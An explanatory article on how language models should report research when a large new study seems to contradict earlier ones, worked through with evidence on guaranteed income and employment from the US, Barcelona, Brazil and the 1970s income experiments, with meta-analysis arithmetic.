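# How language models should present policy evidence when a large new study contradicts earlier findings

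## What happens when someone asks a language model what the research says

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by following patterns in the enormous body of writing it was trained on. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people, including officials, now ask chatbots what research has found about cash benefits, minimum wages and other policies. Sometimes a large new study contradicts much of what earlier studies found, and the model has to cover both in a paragraph or two. What it should say depends on how far the new study should shift a careful reader's view, and on whether the model has access to that study.

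In 2023, a fair short answer to the question "does giving people cash make them work less?" was "probably not much, if at all." *Debunking the Stereotype of the Lazy Welfare Recipient* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2017) had re-analyzed seven trials of government cash programs in six developing countries and found "no systematic evidence" that the programs discouraged work. Much of the wider literature on income and work showed no effect or a weak negative one.

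If someone asks a language model whether a guaranteed income makes people work less, an answer based only on one 2024 trial would be "yes, somewhat." *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studied a program that gave 1,000 low-income Americans a guaranteed income, meaning regular cash with no conditions on behavior or spending. They received $1,000 a month for three years. The payments lowered labor market participation by 2.0 percentage points and working time by 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week.

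Both answers accurately report real findings, but users who saw only one would form different views depending on which they saw. The second answer is also out of date, because its figure of 2.0 points comes from an earlier version of the paper. Vivalt and colleagues revised the paper in September 2025, and the fall in participation is now 3.9 points, with a fall in working time of one to two hours a week.

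### The tools for reading a study

In a randomized trial, researchers assign a policy by lot, so that the groups differ only by chance and by the policy. The cash trial shows why the control group matters. OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, a summary from the organization behind the study, reports that 58% of recipients had jobs at enrollment, when the COVID-19 pandemic had pushed unemployment up, and 72% had jobs at the end. In the control group, 2,000 people who got only $50 a month, employment rose from 59% to 74%. That rise shows roughly what would have happened to the recipients without the larger payments, so the useful comparison is between 72% and 74% at the end, not the recipients' 14-point rise.

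Researchers often cannot assign a policy at random, so they look for a policy change that reached some people and not others for reasons that had little to do with those people's own choices. Economists have used Alaska's yearly dividend in this way, and lottery wins in a similar way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state starts paying every adult a dividend and its employment rate goes from 60% to 62%, while the rate in a similar neighboring state goes from 60% to 63%. The researcher subtracts the second state's change from the first's and attributes the difference, a fall of one percentage point, to the dividend.

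That holds only if the two states would otherwise have changed in the same way. If a large factory opened next door in the same year, it caused some of that point. Vivalt and colleagues describe this problem in research on the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US tax benefit for low earners. Its expansions coincided with other reforms and a strong economy, and economists have argued over the estimates ever since. But studies of this kind can cover whole states for many years, which would be too expensive for most trials.

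Chance would leave a gap between two groups even if the policy did nothing. In the cash trial, the groups were a point apart at enrollment, before the payments could have had any effect. The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be from the true value by chance alone. Suppose a trial has *n* people in each group, and 70% of recipients and 74% of controls have jobs at the end. The estimate is −4 points, and its standard error is the square root of (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.74 × 0.26) ÷ *n*. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true effect.

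| People in each group | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −4 points | 4.0 | −11.9 to +3.9 |
| 1,000 | −4 points | 2.0 | −7.9 to −0.1 |
| 4,000 | −4 points | 1.0 | −6.0 to −2.0 |

Quadrupling the number of people in a trial halves the standard error. The smallest of these imaginary trials has the same estimate as the other two, but its interval includes zero, so its paper would probably report no significant effect on employment. "No significant effect" can mean either that the effect is close to zero or that the study was too small to tell, and a short summary usually omits the number that would let a reader decide which.

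A meta-analysis statistically pools the estimates of many studies on one question. The basic method weights each estimate by one divided by its squared standard error. For example, two small earlier trials with estimates of 0 and +1, each with a standard error of 2, would get a weight of 0.25 each. The largest trial from the table, with an estimate of −4 and a standard error of 1, would get a weight of 1. The pooled estimate would be (0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 1 × −4) ÷ 1.5 = −2.5, compared with a plain average of −1. The method assumes that all three trials estimate the same effect. If the effect differs from place to place, the large trial should get a smaller share of the weight.

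In an earlier version of their paper, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2015) did something similar with real data, pooling five trials with comparable designs to improve the odds of detecting any effect. They again found no effect on work outside the household, and only a small, statistically weak fall of about one point in work inside it.

The last pair of terms describes the same arithmetic from the reader's side. A prior is what one believes before taking new evidence into account, and a posterior is what one believes afterwards. A reader who knew only the two small invented trials would have a prior centered on +0.5, with a standard error of about 1.4. The usual formula for combining it with the new trial is:

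posterior = (prior ÷ *s*₀² + new estimate ÷ *s*₁²) ÷ (1 ÷ *s*₀² + 1 ÷ *s*₁²)

Here *s*₀ is the standard error of the prior and *s*₁ that of the new trial. The result is again −2.5 because the evidence is the same. If dozens of earlier trials had found no effect, the reader might have a much firmer prior, centered on zero with a standard error of 0.5. The same new trial would then move the reader's estimate only to −0.8.

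A language model doesn't need to show these calculations. But if it would have answered "no effect" last year and answers "−4 points" this year because of one trial, it has in effect given all the earlier evidence zero weight, and if its answer doesn't change at all, it has given the new trial zero weight.

### Where the answer comes from

The first source of the model's answer is its training text. During pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly has the model predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a document, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely. *AI Agents for Economic Research* (Korinek, 2025), a guide for economists, similarly describes ordinary chatbots as predicting text token by token, based on training data and later fine-tuning. This process doesn't build a dated catalogue of studies from which someone could remove a study when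 a better one appears.

Language models best retain claims that are repeated often in their training data. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found that models recall scholarly references more accurately the more scholars have written on the topic, and that larger models recall them better. Their proposed explanation, which they present as consistent with their data but not proven, is that a network has to store more facts than it has separate room for, so the facts interfere with one another. On this account, a model recalls a fact when its signal, which grows with repetition, is stronger than the interference, and larger networks have less interference.

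This matters for the cash question because writers have had nine years to repeat a 2017 paper's conclusion in other papers, textbooks and blog posts. They have had a little over two years to repeat the 2024 trial's findings, and barely one to repeat its revised figures. *ViAdminShift* (2026), which concerns Vietnam's redrawn administrative map, suggests that models may fall back on the old map partly because older text is abundant. *LMEnt* (2025) points to influences besides repetition on what a model retains, including the stage of training at which a fact first appears. Widely repeated claims can also be false, and Korinek warns economists that models sometimes reproduce common misconceptions from their training data.

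A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* reference page gives a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of June 2026 for a model released on September 1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives April 30, 2026. Such dates can be off in either direction. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates that reliable knowledge in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ends about ten months before its declared cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can also run a few months past the stated date, and that a developer's date may cover only pretraining, while data from later stages adds slightly newer information.

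Both the 2024 trial and its 2025 revision came out well before the training cutoffs of today's leading models. If one of those models still gives the 2023 answer, the more likely explanation is that its training text included the newer work, but far less of it than of the older conclusion.

Retrieval, which means fetching documents while answering, gives a model text that it was not trained on. The model or the software around it writes a search query, a search engine returns pages, and the software adds their text to the prompt before the model answers. Search is not always available. Anthropic's *Models overview* treats web search as a separate tool, which an organization's administrator can disable. When search runs, the answer depends on which pages it returns. Korinek judged in August 2025 that research agents could work through hundreds of sources in minutes but sometimes struggled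 to identify the most important papers on a question.

Once the new text is in the prompt, it may disagree with what the model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives a simple example. Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained only on text from before that match has the wrong champion in memory, and one sentence in the prompt can supply the right one. The model should usually follow the prompt, but not always, because the text in the prompt may be false.

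A new trial of a policy usually adds to the evidence from earlier trials, whereas Spain replaced Argentina as football champion. A language model that treats the newest document as a replacement for older ones will name the right champion but give the wrong answer about cash transfers.

The remaining influence is later training, or post-training. Anthropic (2026) writes that its Claude models go through substantial post-training after pretraining, to make them effective assistants that act on the values the company has set down. Post-training shapes much of an answer's tone and caution, including how firmly it commits, how many qualifications it includes, and whether it offers an opinion. It can also change how likely a model is to follow the prompt over its memory. Fouilhé and colleagues found that whether it becomes more or less likely differs between model families.

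Developers publish some of their aims for how models behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, lists "selective emphasis" as a way of creating a false impression and describes deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as "epistemic cowardice". On political questions, Anthropic wants Claude to lean toward balanced information while staying accurate and comprehensive. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that models should avoid steering users with an agenda.

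Those last two aims can conflict on a subject like cash benefits. Whether a government should pay a guaranteed income is partly a matter of values, so a balanced treatment is appropriate. But the evidence on whether the payments in a particular trial reduced employment may well favor one side. A model that has learned to sound balanced on the first question could easily do the same on the second.

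### Four ways the answer can fail

An answer is stale when it presents a finding as current after later evidence has overturned or revised it, such as the 2.0-point fall from the first version of the cash trial. An answer overreacts to the newest study when it treats one American trial as a reason to dismiss every earlier trial. Selective citation means naming only the studies or reviews that favor one conclusion, and it can mislead even when every study cited is real and correctly described. An answer strikes a false balance when it presents two positions as equally supported although the evidence favors one.

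Fixing one of these problems can easily cause another. Training a model to prefer the latest source will probably lead to fewer stale answers but more overreaction to new studies. Requiring every answer to mention both sides will reduce selective citation but add some false balance.

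## When a new study contradicts earlier ones and when it only looks that way

Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues studied cash programs in developing countries, while the 2024 American trial took place in Texas and Illinois. Their different findings about work can both be true, so a model would be wrong to tell a user that "new research contradicts earlier findings," however strong either study is.

Statisticians use the word estimand for the exact quantity a study tries to measure: the effect of which policy, on whom, on what outcome, over what period. Two studies contradict each other only if they estimate the same estimand and their results differ by more than chance and known bias allow. In practice that means asking five questions:

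1. Did both studies test the same policy, including its size, its length and what happens to the payment when a recipient earns more?
2. Did they test it on the same kind of people?
3. Did they measure the same outcome in the same way?
4. Did they do so over a similar period and in a similar setting?
5. Is the difference between the results larger than sampling error?

No two real studies are strictly alike on the first four questions, so anyone who dislikes a result can find some difference to explain it away. A difference should count as an explanation only if there is reason to think it changes the effect, preferably from a study that varied it on purpose.

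The fifth question is mostly arithmetic. If the two studies have different participants, and standard errors *s*₁ and *s*₂, then:

standard error of the difference = √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)

If two estimates differ by more than 1.96 times the standard error of their difference, the gap is larger than chance would usually produce. People often compare only whether each result is statistically significant, so a paper that found a significant effect and one that didn't can seem to disagree even when the gap between their estimates is small enough to be chance. Known bias needs a separate judgment, because a study that lost track of many participants or randomized them incorrectly can be off by far more than its standard error suggests.

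### One trial with several answers

The American trial ran from November 2020 to October 2023. Its recipients were aged 21 to 40, and the $1,000 monthly payments raised their household income by about 40%. In the January 2026 version of their paper, which supersedes the September 2025 one, Vivalt and colleagues estimate that employment fell by 4.1 percentage points (standard error 1.7). Recipients worked 1.3 fewer hours a week (standard error 0.6), and their own yearly income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 lower than the control group's. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount.

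The 4.1-point figure combines two sources with quite different results. Surveys showed a fall in employment of 2.3 points, with a standard error of 1.2, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Records that employers file with state unemployment insurance agencies showed a fall of 6.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0, which is clearly significant. If two teams had each published one of these estimates, a chatbot might well have reported that research on the program was "mixed".

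Part of the gap could come from contract and gig jobs, which the state records leave out. A recipient who left a regular job to drive for a ride-sharing company would appear jobless in the records but employed in the survey. Vivalt and colleagues looked for such a shift and found no evidence of it. They prefer the combined figure, which uses the records for participants who agreed to share them and could be matched, and surveys for the rest. That seems reasonable, but the estimated fall in employment still depends heavily on what counts as employment.

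The size of the effect also depends on when the researchers measured it. The effects grew during the program, with clear reductions in its second and third years. Near the end, recipients may have begun to catch up, perhaps because they knew the payments were about to stop and had started looking for work. After the program, the gap in the state records was smaller and no longer statistically significant. A one-year trial of the same payments would probably have shown a smaller effect.

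Other American trials had found no effect on employment, so this one appears to overturn them. The best known, Baby's First Years, gave 400 low-income new mothers in four cities $333 a month and 600 others $20 a month, with payments planned for 72 months. It found no effect on whether the mothers worked.

Mothers of newborns face different choices from other adults under 40, but the size of the payment matters at least as much. The payments to the two groups of mothers differed by $313 a month, compared with $950 in the larger trial, whose control group got $50. If the effect on work were proportional to the money, the 4.1-point fall would shrink to about 1.4 points. If half of the mothers would have had jobs anyway, the formula from the previous section gives the mothers' trial a standard error of about 3.2 points, so it would nearly always miss an effect that small. Its null result is therefore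 compatible both with no effect on work and with the 1.4-point fall implied by the larger trial.

The same caution applies to averages across American programs. For example, *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots in the United States?* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) reports an average 0.8-point rise in employment across 30 randomized pilots.

### Barcelona and the price of taking a job

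A second recent trial found a much larger effect. Between 2017 and 2019, Barcelona's city council tested a guaranteed income on poor families in ten neighborhoods, assigning 822 households to the program and 378 to a control group by public lottery. Verlaat, Todeschini and Ramos, in *The employment effects of a means-tested guaranteed income policy* (2025), report that after almost two years the main recipients were 10.2 percentage points less likely to be working, with a standard error of 3.4. Since 47% of the control group had jobs, this is a relative fall of 22%.

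The Barcelona payments shrank when recipients earned more, but the American payments did not. Economists have long expected this difference to matter. They usually split the effect of a benefit on work into two parts. The income effect occurs because people with more money can afford to work less. The substitution effect arises when a benefit shrinks as earnings rise, because an hour of work then adds less to a family's income.

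Some families in the trial were on full withdrawal, meaning they lost a euro of benefit for every euro earned. If someone in a family receiving €490 a month, roughly the average at the start, took a part-time job paying €400, the family's benefit would drop to €90 and its total income would still be €490. Other families lost 25 cents of each euro earned up to €250 and 35 cents of each euro after that. With the same job, the family's benefit would fall by only €115, and its total income would rise to €775.

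The city also assigned these two rules by lot, so the trial shows directly that the difference between them affects employment. Relative to the control group, employment fell by 34% under full withdrawal and by 16% under partial withdrawal. In social security records, the gap between the two rules was 8.4 percentage points, larger than chance would usually produce. In survey answers, the gap was about half as large and not statistically significant, though those answers are also consistent with a gap of 8.4 points.

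Verlaat and colleagues also tried to isolate the income effect. Under some strong assumptions, they estimated that each extra $100 a month, adjusted for Spanish prices, reduces the chance of working by about 0.6 points. At that rate, the American trial's extra $950 a month would reduce it by 5.7 points. This is a crude extrapolation from families in Barcelona to individuals in Dallas and Chicago, but the result is within the American trial's 95% confidence interval, which runs from −7.4 to −0.8. The two trials appear to be evidence of a similar income effect, with benefit withdrawal further reducing work in Barcelona.

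The answer to the fifth question depends on the scale. The two estimates are 6.1 percentage points apart, and the standard error of the difference is 3.8, so the gap is 1.6 standard errors and could be chance. But far fewer people in the Barcelona control group had jobs. As a share of the control group's employment rate, the fall is 22% in Barcelona and between 5% and 6% in the OpenResearch study, using the 74% rate from OpenResearch's summary. On that scale the gap is about 2.1 standard errors, just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. A model that quotes "4.1" from one abstract and "22%" from the other is comparing percentage points with percentages, which makes the disagreement look far larger than either calculation supports.

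Bias might explain Barcelona's larger number, because the trial had more serious problems than the American one. Attrition, the share of participants whose outcomes are missing at the end, was 25% in Barcelona's survey, compared with 4% in the American trial. Households in the program were also 15 percentage points more likely to answer the final survey than control households. The trial had no public analysis plan fixed in advance, which leaves more room for choosing a favorable method after seeing the data. The best evidence against attrition bias comes from social security records, which covered nearly everyone in both groups and showed an 11-point fall in June 2019, about the same as the survey. The estimate for July was somewhat smaller, at 8.2 points.

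The studies also appear to conflict on what happened after the payments stopped. In Barcelona, employment among former recipients remained lower for at least six months, and the gap began to narrow only toward the end of that period. In the American trial, the estimated difference after the program was still fairly large but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the two results don't show that employment recovered among the Americans but not among the Barcelonans.

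Policies with the same name can differ even more than these two. Verlaat and colleagues point to a Finnish "basic income" experiment that replaced minimum unemployment benefits with an unconditional payment of the same size and had no effect on employment. Recipients did not start out with more money, so any income effect would have been small. A model that contrasts the Finnish result with the American one is comparing a change in benefit rules with a large increase in income.

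### Where cash increased work

In poorer countries, cash transfers often have the opposite effect on labor supply, meaning whether people work and how many hours. In *Unconditional Cash Transfers*, Crosta, Karlan and colleagues (2024) combined 115 randomized studies of 72 programs in low- and middle-income countries. They used a Bayesian meta-analysis, which starts from an explicit prior and updates it with all the studies together. They found strong positive average effects on ten of thirteen outcomes, including labor supply.

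This result is consistent with the earlier paper by Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, which found essentially no effect. That paper covered far fewer programs, and "no systematic evidence that cash discourages work" is what one would expect to find whether cash does nothing or modestly encourages work. The newer result makes the older one more precise, so it would be wrong to tell a user that economists used to think cash had no effect in poor countries and have now changed their minds.

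A recent study of Brazil is the most striking case, because the policy gave families so little incentive to earn more. In 2012 the government expanded Bolsa Família, its national cash program for poor families. It would now top up the income of any family that had less than 70 reais per person a month (about $35 then), including existing benefits, to that amount. A family with 50 reais per person got 20 more, but if its earnings then rose by 10 reais per person, the top-up would fall by 10. In Barcelona, this kind of full withdrawal reduced employment the most.

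Yet Best, Lobel and Neto (2026), in *Cash Transfers and Productive Inclusion*, found that the expansion increased employment by 4.8% and total earnings by 5%. They compared families who qualified for the top-up with somewhat less poor families who did not, before and after the reform, using government records that cover almost all low-income Brazilians. (The 4.8 is a percentage of the employment rate, so it is not the mirror image of the American trial's 4.1 points.)

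Income and substitution effects would both reduce work here, so something else must have had the opposite effect. Economists have two main explanations. The first is a credit constraint. Someone who could earn more with a sewing machine, goods to sell or a bus ticket to the city may be unable to borrow the money, and a cash payment solves that problem. The second, which Best and colleagues favor, is that people who are hungry or ill cannot work to their full ability, so meeting their basic needs makes them more productive and makes a job worth taking.

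Their health data fit that story well. Among eligible families, hospital admissions fell by 8% overall and by 38% for under-nutrition, spending on medicine went up by about half, and the chance of a death in the household fell by 14%. They estimate that the expansion prevented roughly 1,000 deaths. That is good evidence that the money relieved serious deprivation. It is weaker evidence that better health caused the rise in employment, since both could follow from the cash by separate routes, and the economists built their model partly to account for a result they already had. I would be more convinced

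 if the rise in employment faded among recipients who already had enough food and medicine.

The Brazilian study also did not assign families to the program at random. Families often fall below a poverty line in a bad year and recover afterwards with or without help, which would make any program aimed at the poorest look more effective than it is. Part of the data also comes from employers' reports of formal jobs, so a worker who moves from an unregistered job to a registered one looks newly employed. On its own, the study would be weak evidence that cash increases work in poor countries. The meta-analysis finds an effect in the same direction and is based on randomized trials, which makes that direction a good deal more believable.

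The Brazil and Barcelona results can both be right if cash leads people to work more only where they lack food, medicine or the means to borrow. Both programs topped up the incomes of poor families and withdrew the benefit as earnings rose. The main difference is how poor the recipients were. Brazil's income limit was about $35 per person a month, while Barcelona offered a family of four up to €1,297, or 70% to 80% of the local poverty line.

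The American data give that account some indirect support. Vivalt and colleagues asked recipients about obstacles to work, such as transportation and childcare, and found no significant reduction in them. Recipients became more interested in starting businesses, but the number who started one didn't rise significantly, although the data can't exclude a rise of up to 2.5 points. Where cash doesn't remove an obstacle to work, its effect on work is mostly the income effect.

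### A real contradiction, fifty years old

The clearest conflict in this literature is between two interpretations of the same experiments. Starting in 1968, governments in the United States and Canada ran five randomized trials of a negative income tax, a guaranteed payment that shrinks by a set share of each dollar earned. For decades, reviewers reported that the reductions in work were usually small and often not statistically significant.

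Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?*, reanalyzed the data on two-parent families and got much larger estimates. In Denver, women's employment fell by 21% to 22%. In New Jersey and Manitoba, it fell by 17% to 26%, and women's hours fell by 32% to 36%. Men reduced their work by 6% to 10% in Denver, Manitoba and the Pennsylvania site of the New Jersey experiment.

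The new analysis covers the same policy, families and years as the older ones, so the answer to each of the first four questions is close to yes. The formula for the fifth doesn't apply because the two sets of estimates share participants and so aren't independent. The researchers handled the data differently in the new analysis.

In New Jersey, the original analysts kept only couples who stayed together and answered nearly every survey, which left 693 of 1,357 families. They used only the middle two years of the three-year experiment. In Manitoba, the government closed the project without paying for any analysis, and most of the records stayed on paper. Riddell and Riddell could not reproduce the one published study of work effects there, whose sample sizes didn't match the official documentation. They digitized the missing files, which increased the sample by about 65%, to 821 couples.

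Reviewers cited the New Jersey estimate as the effect of the program, and on that reading the two accounts can't both be right, though one could argue that the New Jersey analysts estimated something slightly different, the effect on stable couples. The new account looks more credible because it uses more of the families and explains the errors in the old numbers. But it is still one discussion paper by two economists, who had not released their newly collected data when it came out. A model should therefore report it as a strong challenge to the older view and say that other researchers have not yet redone the analysis.

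The same paper shows how a known bias can create an apparent contradiction. In Gary, Indiana, and in Seattle, the groups differed too much before the payments began for the lottery to have worked, so Riddell and Riddell set those sites aside. Excluding Seattle also removes the evidence for a famous finding that guaranteed payments raised divorce rates. That finding came from pooling Seattle with Denver, but the effect appeared only in Seattle. Anyone who cited Denver or Manitoba as contradicting it was comparing two sites where the lottery worked with one where it failed.

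Even the larger estimates don't apply to everyone in the experiments. Verlaat and colleagues cite an earlier paper by the Riddells that found no effect on work among single mothers at the sites where the lottery had worked. One summary can therefore say that the 1970s experiments showed large reductions in work and another that they showed no reduction, and both can be accurate if the first is about married women and the second about single mothers.

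| Pair of findings | Main difference | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| American trial and Baby's First Years, on employment | Size of payment; recipients | No. The smaller trial would probably miss the expected effect |
| American trial and Barcelona | Benefit withdrawal | No on direction. The gap in size is borderline |
| Barcelona and Brazil | Depth of poverty | Probably not. Both can be true where they were measured |
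| American trial and the meta-analysis of poorer countries | Country income; recipients' needs | No. They answer different questions |
| Old and new analyses of the 1970s experiments | Handling of the data | Yes |

### Did the trials measure the right thing?

People can also agree on every number and still disagree about what the trials showed. In August 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that guaranteed income had helped Americans much less than its supporters, Piper included, had hoped. Matt Bruenig, who runs the People's Policy Project, a left-wing think tank, objected that Piper was judging cash benefits by the wrong outcomes.

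Plenty of evidence supports Piper's view. Sarah Miller, one of the economists on the American trial, lists its companion papers on a page titled *New Research*. Stress and food security improved at first, but the gains soon faded. The team found no improvement in physical health and could rule out even a very small one. Most educational outcomes in children's school records did not change meaningfully, and recipients' net worth was about the same as the control group's. Supporters of guaranteed income had often promised these kinds of benefits. If $36,000 per person doesn't produce them, a government that wants healthier adults or better-educated children should probably spend the money on something else.

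Bruenig argues that cash benefits exist to get income to people who have too little of it. We don't judge a retirement pension by whether it improves pensioners' blood pressure. By Bruenig's standard, the American program succeeded. According to Miller's page, recipients' households spent at least $300 a month more, with the largest increases for housing, food and cars. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that, even after counting the tax revenue lost because people worked less, each dollar of net public cost would be worth about a dollar to recipients. A three-year payment to scattered individuals also can't show what people would do with an income they could rely on for life.

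Piper has the stronger argument about whether the trials delivered what advocates had predicted. Bruenig is right that a null result on health doesn't settle whether the payments are worth making, because that depends on what the payments are for. A language model can report whether the trials met the predictions as a finding, but it should present whether the payments are worth making as a disagreement about goals.

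Baby's First Years featured in this debate because its researchers had found no significant effect on the children's development at age four. The effect on mothers' employment is a separate estimand. The children's test scores don't show whether cash makes people work less, so a model that includes them in an answer to that question, perhaps under the heading of "disappointing results", wrongly makes the case against cash look stronger. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and use the absence of an effect on mothers' employment to soften the disappointing result for the children.

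### Can a language model tell the difference?

*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) tested something close to this skill with invented biology experiments. For example, three laboratories, A, B and C, might repeat some of one another's experiments, but a copying error may have reversed all the results of one or more laboratories, so that every increase appears as a decrease. If A and B report the same direction for a shared experiment, either both laboratories' results are reversed or neither's are. The same is true of B and C if they agree on a second experiment. But if A and C disagree on a third, exactly one of them has reversed results, which is impossible given the other two clues. The solver has to find the explanation that fits the most clues.

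The real puzzles each had 12 laboratories and 24 clues. The best explanation fitted 23 clues, one runner-up fitted 22, and no other explanation fitted more than 21. When the researchers stated the clues directly as logical relations, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the best explanation in 90% of 48 cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 96%.

The researchers then rewrote the same clues as ordinary laboratory reports, so a model had to work out which reports described the same experiment. In one version, the second-best explanation was the one a biologist would expect. Claude Opus 5 now found the best explanation in only 27% of cases and chose the second-best in 71%. In another version, which kept the same logic but removed the biological reason to prefer the second-best explanation, it found the best one in 79% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 65% of cases in the first version and 77% in the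 second, a difference that could be due to chance.

Favoring the expected answer isn't always a mistake. The runner-up fitted only one clue fewer, and a scientist with good reason to trust the textbook might choose it too. Zeevi and colleagues don't claim that sticking to the clues is more scientific. In the previous section's terms, a firm prior should outweigh a small amount of new evidence. But someone who reads only the final answer can't tell whether it came from the evidence or the prior.

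A model can fall back on two strong expectations about the cash question. Introductory economics predicts that people with more money will work less, while a widely repeated body of research from poorer countries concludes that they don't. A model that relies on the economics may treat Brazil as an anomaly, while one that relies on the research may treat the American trial as an outlier or overlook that the two studies describe different people. This is a guess about how the same weakness would affect policy evidence, which Zeevi and colleagues did not test.

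Claude Opus 5 found the best explanation in 44% of cases when the researchers asked it to put the biology-favored reports into formal terms before answering. That rose to 92% when they added a sentence saying that two laboratories had independently performed each experiment. The sentence did not reveal which reports belonged together. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well with the sentence (85%) and without it (88%).

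For policy questions, the nearest equivalent would be for the model to list each study's policy, participants, outcome and period before deciding whether the studies conflict. A reader could then at least see that the apparent contradiction was between a study of $1,000 a month in Dallas and a study of a top-up to $35 a month in Brazil.

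## How much weight one large study deserves

When a new trial and the earlier ones measure nearly the same thing, a user reasonably wants one answer that draws on all of them. A large trial should usually count for more in that answer than a small one. How much more depends on whether the policy has a similar effect everywhere and whether the researchers kept track of the people they enrolled.

### Where the weights come from

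The basic weights in a meta-analysis, 1 ÷ SE² for a study with standard error SE, make the pooled estimate as precise as possible. Take two studies with standard errors *s*₁ and *s*₂, and give them weights of *w* and 1 − *w*. If their errors are independent, then:

squared standard error of the weighted average = *w*²*s*₁² + (1 − *w*)²*s*₂²

This is smallest when *w* ÷ (1 − *w*) = *s*₂² ÷ *s*₁², so a study with half the standard error of another gets four times its weight. The same rule holds for any number of studies.

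The calculation treats every study as a measurement of one number. But a cash program might reduce employment by five points in one city and one point in another, because wages, childcare or the people who enrolled were different. Statisticians measure this between-study variation with τ (tau), the standard deviation of the true effects across settings. A study can now miss the average effect because of chance, which adds SE² to its expected squared error, or because its setting is unusual, which adds τ². The best weights become:

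weight = 1 ÷ (SE² + τ²)

If τ is zero, this is the old formula. Otherwise, enrolling more people shrinks SE but not τ, so no study's weight can exceed 1 ÷ τ².

### Thirty American pilots

Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 122 American guaranteed-income pilots that began between 2017 and 2025. Thirty were randomized trials with published employment results. On average, the payments in those 30 raised employment by 0.8 percentage points. In the four pilots with at least 500 recipients, the payments lowered it by an average of 3.2 points, so the other 26 averaged a gain of about 1.4 points.

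In the weighting formulas, a large trial's weight relative to small pilots depends heavily on τ. This illustration assumes that half of all participants work and that everyone answers the final survey. The median pilot had 151 recipients, and the median control group had 175 people. A pilot of that size has a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points. A trial with 1,000 recipients and 2,000 controls, like the OpenResearch study, has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The squared standard errors, before rounding, are 30.8 and 3.75. If τ is zero, the large trial gets as much weight as 30.8 ÷ 3.75, or about eight, of the small pilots. If τ is 3 points, it gets as much weight as (30.8 + 9) ÷ (3.75 + 9), or about three.

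The same assumptions, applied to the sizes and effects of all thirty pilots, give these pooled results:

| τ, in points | Small pilots that one large trial is worth | Weight on the four largest pilots | Pooled effect on employment, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2 | 58% | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 30% | +0.7 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 20% | +0.9 | 1.4 |

Even the sign of the average depends on τ, although none of the three pooled effects is clearly different from zero.

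The pilots' results vary much more than chance would explain, from a fall of 19 points in Montgomery County, Maryland, to a rise of 20 in Denver. A standard method of estimating τ from these results gives 5 or 6 points. The true variation is probably smaller, because that estimate also includes differences in how well researchers ran the pilots and what they measured. Some pilots, for example, counted unpaid care at home as employment.

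Corinth and Mayhew don't calculate a weighted average, because they think the pilots differ too much in participants and methods to pool credibly. That's a sensible reason for caution. But a plain average of thirty pilots also weights them, giving a pilot with 110 recipients as much influence as one with 3,202. That would be best only if τ were so large that sample size hardly mattered.

The −3.2 also depends on the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff from 500 recipients to 400 adds three pilots, including Denver's, which had 402, and the average for all seven is +0.9.

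Other research on income and work doesn't settle the matter. Corinth and Mayhew convert the effects into income elasticities, the percentage change in employment for each one percent rise in income. The average is −0.18 for the four large pilots and +0.04 for all the pilots with enough data. They cite two reviews of earlier research whose figures, from −0.12 to 0, fall between those averages. Individual studies vary more widely. One that used the 2021 expansion of the federal child tax credit found −0.34 for parents of young children.

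A chatbot that quotes only the +0.8 or only the −3.2 has therefore chosen a weighting without telling the user. It would do better to say that the small pilots found both rises and falls, that three of the four largest found falls of 4 to 5 points, and that the fourth found almost no change.

### The trial's own setting and everywhere else

Suppose τ is 3 points and a trial in one city has so many participants that chance doesn't affect its result. That result would still typically differ from the average effect across cities by about 3 points. Five sound pilots in five cities, each with about 150 recipients, would estimate that average slightly more accurately.

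The huge trial would still be excellent evidence about its own city. The best estimate for a particular setting combines the local result with the average from elsewhere, giving the local result a weight of τ² ÷ (τ² + SE²), where τ is the standard deviation of true effects across settings and SE is the local result's standard error. If τ is 3 points, the local result gets 71% of the weight for a trial the size of OpenResearch's and 23% for the median pilot.

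For example, the pilot in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had 130 recipients and measured a 17-point rise in employment. If the average effect elsewhere were zero, the best estimate for Cambridge would be a rise of about 3.5 points. The same calculation would reduce the 4.1-point fall in the OpenResearch trial to about 2.9 points. So a large trial's result can be taken largely at face value for the people it studied, even if it deserves limited weight in an average.

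Someone who asks what a guaranteed income would do in a new city needs a wider range than either calculation gives. With τ at 3 points, the pooled estimate in the table is +0.7, but the 95% range for a single new city is about −5.5 to +6.9. A model could truthfully tell that person that the average effect is probably small, but that the effect in their city might be larger in either direction.

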